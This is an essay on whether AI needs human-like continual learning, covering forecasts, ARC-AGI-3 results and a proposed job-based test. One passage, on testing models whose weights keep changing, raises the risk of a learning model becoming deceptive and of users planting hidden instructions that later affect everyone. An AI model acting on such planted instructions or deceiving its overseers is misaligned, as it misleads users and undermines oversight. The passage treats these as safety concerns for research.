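| Sutskever | November 2025 | A system that learns as well as a person | 2030 to 2045 |

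The forecasts differ partly because people are forecasting different things. Patel expected companies to release something called continual learning in 2026 and thought it would be real progress, so he and Douglas could both be right. Mowshowitz would bet on an earlier date than 2032. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects slow progress overall but suspects that this limitation will last only until somebody finds a trick, as happened with reasoning models.

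### The argument from the job

Patel's case for a new kind of learner is spread over several essays and interviews. Its main argument has three premises.

1. Much work depends on local knowledge that people can gain only on the job.
2. Experience of that kind is scarce, and nobody can replay it.
3. A learner that needs an enormous number of trials cannot master a skill from scarce experience.

If all three are true, today's methods will not produce a system that can do whole jobs.

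Patel supports the first premise with a conversation he had at a dinner. A biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook problem and that training a model to do it would be easy. Patel thinks the researcher missed the point, because each lab prepares its slides differently and the next small task would need another training run. By contrast, a new lab assistant needs only a few explanations and corrections.

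This is a good example of knowledge that is hard to put into words but not necessarily hard to show. The laboratory could give a model twenty labelled slides as examples in its context window, without a training run, and see how well it did. Patel doesn't report anyone trying this.

Some of Patel's other examples are easier to answer. An AI coding tool sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because its summary of the session left out the reason for the change. Mowshowitz suggests putting the reason in a code comment, as a human programmer would. Patel also found that a model helping with an essay became useful after about four paragraphs, once it had seen his rewrites, but had forgotten his style by the next session. Mowshowitz would save some of those rewrites and load them each time. He even doubts the saxophone comparison, since a model can receive far more written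 guidance than a student can read and can use other software to play the notes.

Nobody has measured how much of a typical job would survive this treatment. Mowshowitz cites an estimate that people spend one hour learning for every two hours of work, and that a little less than half of that learning happens on the job. The estimate came from a language model, so it is little better than a guess. In 2025 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought that a lack of local knowledge was not usually the main limit, because AI systems often failed at software work through plain confusion. The first premise is probably true of many jobs, but it is unclear how much of the work it affects.

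The second premise combines two claims. Experience of one laboratory is scarce, but an AI company that serves billions of sessions has plenty of experience overall. Nobody can rerun a court case, but a firm can store the record and train on it repeatedly, as Fallah and colleagues did with conversations. However, nobody can tell from the record what would have happened if the lawyer had asked a different question.

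People also have to learn from events that happen only once. Sutskever thinks they can do this partly because they have a good value function, meaning a sense of how well things are going before the result is known. Suppose a lawyer thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, asks a witness a careless question and then puts her chances at 40 per cent. She can learn to avoid that question without waiting for the verdict, and she may learn a dozen such lessons from one trial. Someone learning to drive can likewise learn from feeling the car drift out of its lane.

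Machines can learn value functions too, as Dreamer 4 does in Minecraft. According to Sutskever, a value function speeds up learning but doesn't make anything possible that would be impossible without it. The function also has to be reliable. Greenblatt says reinforcement learning is worse than human practice because current AI judges its own work poorly and learns too little from each attempt. He argues on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that the method is not different in kind from what people do. He expects both weaknesses to shrink gradually, which would make human-like learning a matter of degree.

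The third premise is true as stated, but it may not apply to a model that has already been pretrained. Patel's ratio of nearly a million covers a model's entire training, whereas the small pretrained model in the CLaaS experiment improved a great deal after only 100 scenarios.

Even a hundred trials may be too many. Patel says that employees do a hundred different things a day that require judgement or local knowledge. If a situation came up once a week and took a hundred attempts to learn, a model would need almost two years to master it, and by then the firm might have changed its procedures. The argument is therefore still a good reason to want a model that learns a lot from each attempt, whether in context or in its weights.

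### Sharing the cost of training

Patel accepts that, for common tasks, inefficient training hardly matters when its cost is spread over billions of sessions. A person who had to read all the public code on the internet to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a model can do this reading and then serve millions of programmers at once.

The reply fails when a skill is used too few times to spread out the cost of training, as some invented figures show. If teaching a model to use a spreadsheet program costs $10 million and the model uses the skill in a billion sessions, the training adds one cent to each session. If teaching a model to recognise macrophages on one laboratory's slides costs only $20,000, but the laboratory looks at 2,000 slides before changing its method, the training adds $10 per slide, and a human assistant may well be cheaper. A company can lower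 the second cost by automating the training, as Greenblatt suggests for Patel's podcasting tasks, but it cannot share the cost among customers who don't need the skill.

How much this matters depends on the job. In "The data black hole at the center of AI", Patel says the companies' fast-growing revenue shows how valuable common tasks are. But he thinks even software engineers regularly face problems unlike anything in the training data, and he would bet that demand for software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026.

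He also argued in December 2025 that if AI models were about to learn on the job, there would be no point in training them beforehand to use web browsers and Excel. Since AI companies pay for so much of this specialised training, he concluded, they must expect models to remain poor at learning such things themselves.

Amodei's explanation, in his conversation with Patel, is that Anthropic wants enough variety for the model to generalise, as happened in pretraining, and does not aim to cover every skill. He remembers an early language model that could continue a list of house sizes and prices with a sensible prediction, although nobody had taught it to. Another, simpler explanation is that better spreadsheet skills are worth money immediately, so a company might pay for them even if it expected a much better learner in two years. What companies buy is therefore weak evidence of what they expect.

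A more ambitious version of the reply is to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers find a better way to learn. Kokotajlo's earlier date depends on this, because he expects AI that programs better than any person to speed up research so much that flexible learning arrives within the same year, rather than in 2032. In December 2025 Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that had defeated people for decades, but by June 2026 he was treating the matter as an open question. At least part of this work is easier to practise than a task such as winning an election, because a research program can run many experiments on small models and measure the results.

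### Pooling what the copies learn

People who call human-like learning the next stage often expect it to do more than make a model as useful as a good employee. Thousands of copies of a model could work in different jobs and combine what they learned, which human workers cannot do directly. Patel wrote in June 2025 that such a model might soon become superintelligent in practice, even without further improvements to its algorithms. Asked about the idea, Sutskever said he thought very rapid economic growth was possible but its speed was hard to predict.

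Each copy would first have to learn well on its own. Somebody would then have to merge the results, and the two-weight model from the discussion of forgetting shows why merging is hard. Suppose two copies start with weights of (0, 0) and go to different firms.

- The first firm needs an output of 1 when the inputs are (1, 1). Its copy ends with weights of (0.5, 0.5).
- The second firm needs an output of 2 when the inputs are (1, 0). Its copy ends with weights of (2, 0).
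- Averaging the weights gives (1.25, 0.25). The merged model outputs 1.5 for the first firm and 1.25 for the second, so it is wrong for both.
- Adding the two sets of changes gives (2.5, 0.5), which is worse for the first firm and still wrong for the second.

Weights of (2, −1) would work for both firms, and ordinary training finds them if it uses examples from each. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has suggested a scheme similar to Patel's, in which a central model trains in batches on what deployed agents have learned. This requires the copies' experience, or at least their answers, as well as their weights.

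Firms may refuse to hand over that experience. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026), Patel expects AI companies to offer lower prices to customers who let the model learn from their sessions, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who don't. Some lessons also shouldn't spread from one firm to another. If one firm files contracts by end date and another by signing date, a model that learns from both has to apply each firm's own rule and must not reveal either firm's secrets to the other.

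This limits how far pooling can answer the argument from the job. Pooling works best for knowledge common to many workplaces, which a developer can already teach in advance at a shared cost. It helps least with knowledge that exists in only one laboratory, though copies might learn from many laboratories how to pick up a new one's habits faster.

Patel also expects diminishing returns. A thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth might see nothing the others had missed. The benefit of having more consultants depends on how many rare problems matter. If each consultant has a 1 in 100 chance of meeting a certain problem, at least one of a thousand will almost certainly meet it. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the probability that any of a thousand consultants will meet it is only about 1 per cent, while at least one of a million almost certainly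 will.

His view of the competition has changed. In December 2025 he did not expect the first company with continual learning to dominate the market, because rivals would soon copy the method and earlier advantages of this kind had not lasted. In August 2026 he predicted that the leader's advantage would grow faster, because better models attract more use, which would improve them further. He added that a customer who changed supplier would lose an assistant with months of experience. The two predictions are compatible, since a method is easier to copy than that experience, but the leader's position is much stronger in the second.

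Separate weights for each customer would also be expensive. A computer serves a model efficiently only when it handles many requests at once with the same weights. Patel roughly estimates that DeepSeek-V3 needs more than 2,400 at a time, and he thinks an individual with a private copy might pay over a hundred times as much for computing. Large companies could generate enough requests to avoid this extra cost. Low-rank adaptation would reduce it for everyone else, because customers could share the main weights.

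### Testing a model that keeps changing

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on tests before release. Inspectors check, for instance, whether a model would help with a cyberattack, and the result stays useful after release because the public uses a model with the same weights. If the weights change every day, the public is soon using a different model from the one inspectors tested.

Patel therefore thinks it would be a mistake to write today's procedure into law. If governments want safety evaluations, he would prefer monthly or quarterly inspections of the companies. But Cursor can release a new version of Composer every five hours, so a quarterly inspection would examine only one of more than 400 versions.

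Updates like Cursor's still arrive in batches, and the company decides when to replace the old weights. It could run automatic tests on every new version and return to an earlier one if something went wrong. Slow tests that need human experts could not keep up with the updates, and separate weights for thousands of customers would multiply the number of versions to test. The hardest case is a model that changes its weights during a session, because nobody could test the new weights before they were used.

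Fixed weights do not make behaviour fully predictable either. A model with a notes file can act differently after reading a new note, and tests before release cannot cover every note it might read. But it is much easier for a developer to inspect or delete a note than to find a harmful lesson among billions of weights.

Most methods for making models behave well also assume that training has finished. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this is a serious problem for safety research, because learning through weight changes may be closer than people think. Patel asks how a developer could guarantee that a model that keeps learning will never become deceptive. If it learns from all its users, some of them could try to plant a hidden instruction that later affects everybody. He compares this to raising children, who will meet strange ideas after they leave home and need enough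 sense to deal with them.

Amodei has said that fixed weights make safety easier because every copy of a model stays the same. In another interview in February 2026, he suggested that the world might choose to avoid continual learning for this reason. He was sceptical of an international treaty to prevent it but did not rule one out. Companies would have a commercial reason to resist. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it in June 2026. If models learned mainly from use, a company that waited that long would miss four months of lessons that its competitors could be gathering.

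### Who raises money on the idea

Several companies now say their purpose is to develop a better kind of learning. The best funded in these accounts is SSI, which had raised $3 billion by Sutskever's November 2025 interview. It planned to focus on research and had no firm answer to how it would make money.

Sutskever argued that this was enough to test a new idea. Larger companies spend much of their money on serving users, developing products and paying sales staff. He also pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 network that helped start the current boom, was trained on only two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel responded with outside estimates that OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Small experiments can reveal a good idea, but the transformer became dominant only after people tried it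 on a much larger scale.

Engram has a narrower aim. Its founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, explain in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that they train a separate model for each team at a customer's firm, mostly by adding small sets of weights to an existing model. To do this, they have to turn the team's documents and conversations into useful training material. Biderman led the 2024 study of low-rank adaptation, one of the company's main tools, so he knows its limits.

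Another company, Noeri, says in a statement of purpose quoted by Clark that "most AI today is trained once and then frozen" while the world keeps changing. Noeri promises "living systems" that learn after release, and says that its work on self-distillation let a model solve hard problems in far fewer attempts. Outsiders could check the claim about attempts by giving two models the same problems, but it is much less clear what would count as evidence that a system was living.

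For Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence, human-like learning mostly means learning from experience that the agent gathers itself. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, but he gives no measurement to make the fraction precise.

A new company has a reason to describe the field this way. It cannot outspend OpenAI or Google on the current approach, so it has to persuade investors that the approach lacks something important that a small team could supply. "Learning like a human" suggests both a serious gap and proof that a solution exists, since people already learn this way. The phrase also makes a company that adds small sets of weights for office teams sound as though it has the same goal as one that wants to replace pretraining. Newsletters for investors repeat the story. The AI Corner,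 for example, calls Sutskever's interview a turning point for founders and investors, although he did not reveal his method.

The established companies have the opposite incentive. Sullivan (2026) reports in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, an article on why new models appear so often, that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public within a year. Both companies have worked hard to convince investors that they have a reliable formula for improving models until the models match and then surpass people at most tasks. An analyst at the research firm Gartner told Sullivan that companies may also time their releases to shape investors' expectations. Amodei's view that learning on the job may be unnecessary fits Anthropic's commercial interests, just as Sutskever's view fits those of SSI.

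## Is human-like learning a real threshold?

Companies such as SSI and Oak Lab present better learning as a threshold that AI has yet to cross. A nuclear reactor has a threshold of this kind. Each atom that splits can cause others to split. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out, and at exactly one the reaction sustains itself. Engineers can measure how close a reactor is to that point.

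Human-like learning would be a threshold in the same sense if it met three requirements. Someone would have to state a test for it. Systems that passed the test would have to be able to do much more than systems that narrowly failed. Some abilities would have to stay out of reach until a system passed, however much developers improved it in other ways. Plenty of real progress meets none of these requirements. For example, someone learning Italian can go from 1,000 words to 10,000 and become fluent without any particular word making the difference.

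### A test made of unfamiliar games

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough data and practice. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

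In his first test, ARC-AGI-1, the solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids and had to work out the rule that turned one grid in each pair into the other. The latest version, which the foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses games instead. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win.

The designers assumed only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. Much of this is on Lake and colleagues' list of what infants bring to learning. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, so players can't rely on familiar objects like the key and door that guided people in Dubey's game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level, so its claim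 that people can solve all the games doesn't mean that every person can.

The score depends on how many actions the machine takes (a) compared with a human baseline (h):

level score = (h/a)²

A machine that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more because they require a fuller understanding of the game. Suppose a machine completes three levels of a five-level game. The human baselines for those levels are 10, 20 and 30 actions, and the machine takes 10, 40 and 30.

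1. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 1, followed by two zeros for the levels it did not finish.
2. Each score is multiplied by the number of its level, which gives 1 + 0.5 + 3 = 4.5.
3. The five level numbers add up to 15, so the score for the game is 4.5/15, or 30 per cent.

The human baseline is less settled than the formula. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation's April paper instead uses roughly the median of the people who completed the level. Neither baseline represents a typical person, because many people never finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

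### From 0.5 per cent to 99.9 per cent

When the foundation released the test, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The July scores in the table come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
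| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own context management | September 2026 | 99.9% |

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) was still reporting the two Astra results on 28 October.

Both came from the same model, but the harness that assembled its input differed. ARC Prize's standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When the record of the game grows too long, it summarises the older part, a step OpenAI calls compaction.

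OpenAI had already found in July that these settings made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol could see its earlier moves but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. With both settings on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as many tokens. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with OpenAI's context management and its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. Keeping its earlier reasoning evidently helped Astra more than thinking longer about each move.

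A harness can also inflate a score by containing the answer. Researchers working with the foundation built one around a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6 from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but left it at zero on another. People had learned the first game and passed on a strategy through the harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer, provided the tester reports them along with the cost. By that rule the 99.9 per cent is a fair score, though 62.7 per cent is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models.

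### Learning without changing a weight

Astra's weights stayed fixed while it played, but it still worked out what each game's controls did, inferred the goal and used what it had learned on harder levels. With OpenAI's context management and maximum reasoning, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not happen.

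Astra's notes show some of how it did this. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which one line might give the turn number and the player's position, items and direction. In another harness, it could also run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others for combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what had happened. It had built a world model out of ordinary code, whereas Dreamer 4's developers had to train one on thousands of hours of video. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent designed to learn the rules of unknown games in the same way, by writing programs.

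These results are strong evidence that a system can learn a new task efficiently without changing its weights. It is less certain how much of the improvement since March came from better learning, because Opus 5 and Astra both came out after the format of the games was public, and their developers could have trained them on similar ones. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games, Witness, on which Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

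The low scores in March also don't prove that models were bad at learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the main difficulty in these games is perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees, because a model that scored zero alone could play very well with the right strategy in its harness. If perception or the harness held earlier models back, some of the rise in scores came from removing that obstacle.

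The score also doesn't measure how much a system thinks. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. Byrnes counts a chess program's games against itself as practice, so he would presumably want to know what Astra did between moves.

The test's largest gap is that it doesn't measure memory from one game to the next. Its designers intended each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, and a player that forgot everything between games could still get full marks. Astra therefore passes a demanding test of learning from little data, but its score doesn't show whether it can continue to learn.

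### A separate score for memory

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, using a standard theory of human intelligence based on a century of ability tests. Each ability counts for 10 points, and one of them is storing new long-term memories.

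| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The memory tasks are ordinary requests, such as summarising the ending of a novel the user showed the system yesterday or laying out a balance sheet according to a standard they discussed earlier in the week. An assistant with a notes file could do some of this. But Hendrycks and colleagues regard long contexts and external search as "capability contortions", which use one strength to hide another weakness. They expect long contexts to fail on work that takes days or weeks, and suggest a module that keeps adjusting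 the model's weights. People could therefore disagree about whether an assistant that lays out the balance sheet correctly deserves the points.

How the scores are combined also matters. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be called generally intelligent, however well it does elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system could score 90 per cent and still have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the results with averages that do not let strengths make up for gaps. One of these, the geometric mean, multiplies the scores together and takes a root, so a single zero sharply lowers the result. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 per cent on the four parts of working memory, for which the ordinary average is 43.8 per cent and the paper's geometric mean is 1.9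 per cent.

Memory looks like a threshold when the scores for ten abilities are combined with a geometric mean, because a system without memory then scores almost nothing overall. In an ordinary average, memory is just one of the ten abilities. This difference comes from the choice of formula, and neither formula can show whether a system needs memory to do anything else.

The same is true of a forecast by Khoja, one of the paper's authors. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, say that continual learning is the only item on the list that needs a breakthrough, and that ordinary engineering will probably deal with the rest. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a system scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A system with no long-term memory can score at most 90 per cent, so his forecast requires progress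 on memory by definition.

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project's website. Some of the 2025 scores are probably out of date. For example, GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means inferring an unstated rule from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 requires a good deal of this.

### Would anything change suddenly?

AI has had at least one change that resembled a threshold. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that relied only on pretraining did badly on ARC-AGI-1 whatever their size, and still do. Scores rose only when systems began to adapt to each puzzle while solving it. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the test's three versions, notes that most approaches had stayed below 20 per cent for five years. Among general-purpose models, the advance came with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. The foundation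 attributes the success of AI coding tools to the same advance. It benefits if its test seems to have predicted important progress, but a new method did raise scores sharply and lead to a useful product. Khoja and Hiscott expect continual learning to need a breakthrough of about that size.

It is harder to tell what changed when Astra passed the human baseline. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it a "meaningful step change", partly because of how efficiently the model learns. But EconoTimes notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of professional work. The best-known measurement of a sudden improvement therefore comes from games with fixed goals, where the same action always has the same effect.

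A steady improvement in learning could also feel sudden to an employer. Suppose an assistant has to apply 20 local rules in a day. If it gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, about 36 per cent of its days will be faultless, and somebody has to check all its work. At 99.5 per cent, about 90 per cent of its days will be faultless, and the firm may stop checking. The jump comes from the number of rules in the job, not from a new kind of learning, and in a job with three rules it would come at a different level of accuracy.

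### What has been possible without human-like learning

In July 2026 models had an odd mix of strengths and weaknesses. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an issue of his newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto asked how a model could tackle open problems in mathematics and train a smaller model by itself, yet score 7.8 per cent on games that people find reasonably easy. OpenAI says the same model solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks of points and lines. In September OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 98 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a test of very advanced mathematics. It attributed the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

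Software is a similar case. In *Do we already have AGI?* (April 2026), Todd judged that AI systems were already at expert level on coding tasks lasting several hours. People who do such work have usually spent years learning on the job, whereas the models trained on far more text than anyone could read and then on large numbers of problems with checkable answers. Research mathematics and half a day's programming have both turned out to be within reach of such methods.

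The foundation thinks reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is right. That describes mathematics and software well, but not most work that takes months. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the research and consulting firm Forrester, says that today's models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up the shared context that a colleague has. Building a business, which Patel discusses on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, is another job where relevant experience is scarce and specific to the situation.

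Patel also expected models to catch up at using ordinary computer programs, and OpenAI now claims that Astra sets a new state of the art in this skill. If OpenAI's own assessment is right, a lagging skill is catching up through the usual kind of training.

The evidence from physical work is mixed. Even if Byrnes is right that no general method can yet learn to drive as a teenager does, Waymo's cars carry passengers without a driver. Engineers achieved this with far more data than a teenager needs and a system built for driving. A robot that could cook in any kitchen would be harder to build this way, because every kitchen is different and nobody can collect a million hours of data in each one. Khoja and Hiscott also note that in late 2025 the best models were only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically plausible. They expected ordinary engineering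 to improve this greatly too.

Current systems lack some abilities, and the most convincing example is working in one place for months. But nobody has shown that better human-like learning is the only way to get these abilities. They may require a new kind of learner, or another two years of developing the current kind may be enough.

### Aircraft and moving targets

One argument for treating human-like learning as a loose goal is that the phrase has five meanings, and a system could meet one without meeting the others. Researchers who tested continual learning found that even this was several capabilities. The people who use the phrase also change the standard. ARC-AGI-2 was released in 2025 as systems improved on the first version, and in July 2026 Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first and 90.4 per cent on the second. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said it was exploring how to test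 open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the gap it tries to measure is a "moving target".

Moving a target isn't always dishonest. The foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its mind after losing. But a line that moves whenever a system approaches it cannot be a threshold like a reactor's critical point. Forrester instead kept a definition it had published 13 months earlier, so it could declare the arrival of a form of AGI that does not adapt over months.

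Aeroplanes are the usual example of succeeding without imitation. They fly without flapping their wings, so an AI system might likewise do a person's work without learning as a person does. This is a good argument against requiring the brain's mechanisms, but a weaker one against requiring what those mechanisms achieve. Early aircraft designers could ignore feathers because they had a clear test that did not involve birds. The machine had to leave the ground under control and stay up.

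Someone who thinks the goal can be exact should therefore do the same for learning, and specify a result without specifying how the learner reaches it. Parts of such a test already exist. ARC-AGI-3 compares machines with people on their first encounter with a task and counts the actions they take. The protocol in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* allows any learning method, gives each the same amount of computing, and tests old tasks after new ones. Byrnes's driving challenge gives the machine as much experience as a human gets. Together, these suggest a test based on a job.

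### Twenty days in an unfamiliar job

Imagine a firm that rents out stage lighting. A new employee answers enquiries, prepares quotes and schedules deliveries, all on a computer, so a machine can do the job without hands. Ten people new to the trade take the job, and so do ten separate copies of an AI system, each in its own copy of the office. Staff play the customers.

1. Every learner gets the same handbook, 160 hours of work over 20 days and half an hour a day with a supervisor. Nobody can restart a case that has gone wrong.
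2. The machine may learn through notes, a long context or changes to its weights. Its developer may not touch it once the job begins, because the result would then partly measure what the developer had learned.
3. On day 11 the firm changes its rule on deposits, so each learner has to replace something it knows.
4. After day 20, each learner handles 100 new cases. Every one depends on local knowledge, such as which theatres pay late, so general reading is not enough to get it right.
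5. The learners then spend 20 days at a firm that hires out camping equipment, where some of the rules are confusingly similar, and take a test there.
6. Finally, they handle another 100 cases for the lighting firm, without a refresher. People and machines may both consult any notes they have kept.

To pass, a system must at least match the median novice in new skill at both firms and in the share of the old skill it retains. The invented results below show three possible outcomes.

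| Learner | Lighting, after 20 days | Camping, after 20 days | Lighting again | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median novice | 70% | 72% | 63% | 90% |
| Machine that keeps notes | 55% | 55% | 55% | 100% |
| Machine that retrains every night | 75% | 78% | 45% | 60% |
| Machine that does both | 74% | 76% | 70% | 95% |

The machine with notes forgets nothing but never becomes as good as the novice. The machine that retrains learns each job better than the novice but forgets two-fifths of the first job while learning the second. Only the machine that both keeps notes and retrains passes the test. An employer who needed help at just one firm might still prefer the machine that only retrains, which is a reason to report all the scores instead of combining them.

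Like the Frostbite comparison, the test ignores how much experience each learner had beforehand. The choice of human baseline would matter as much as it does in ARC-AGI-3, because the best of ten novices might be far ahead of the median. A machine could also practise all night while the people slept. The testers could limit its computing or, more simply, publish the cost beside the score. One pair of firms would prove little, and each pair would become less useful once developers knew about it, so the organisers would need to keep finding new pairs. At $20 an hour, the ten people's wages would total $64,000, compared with about $26,000 for Astra's best run in the standard harness of ARC-AGI-3.

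Such a test would make one meaning of human-like learning precise, but its pass mark might not be a real threshold. To find out, researchers would have to test successive models and track how much work firms gave them. If firms handed over a little more work each time scores rose, from 40 to 50 to 60 per cent, the novice's 70 would be just another point on the scale. If firms began to leave systems alone for months only after they had passed, the pass mark would look much more like a threshold. And if even one system failed the test badly but still ran the lighting firm well for a year, that would show that the job had never needed this kind of learning.
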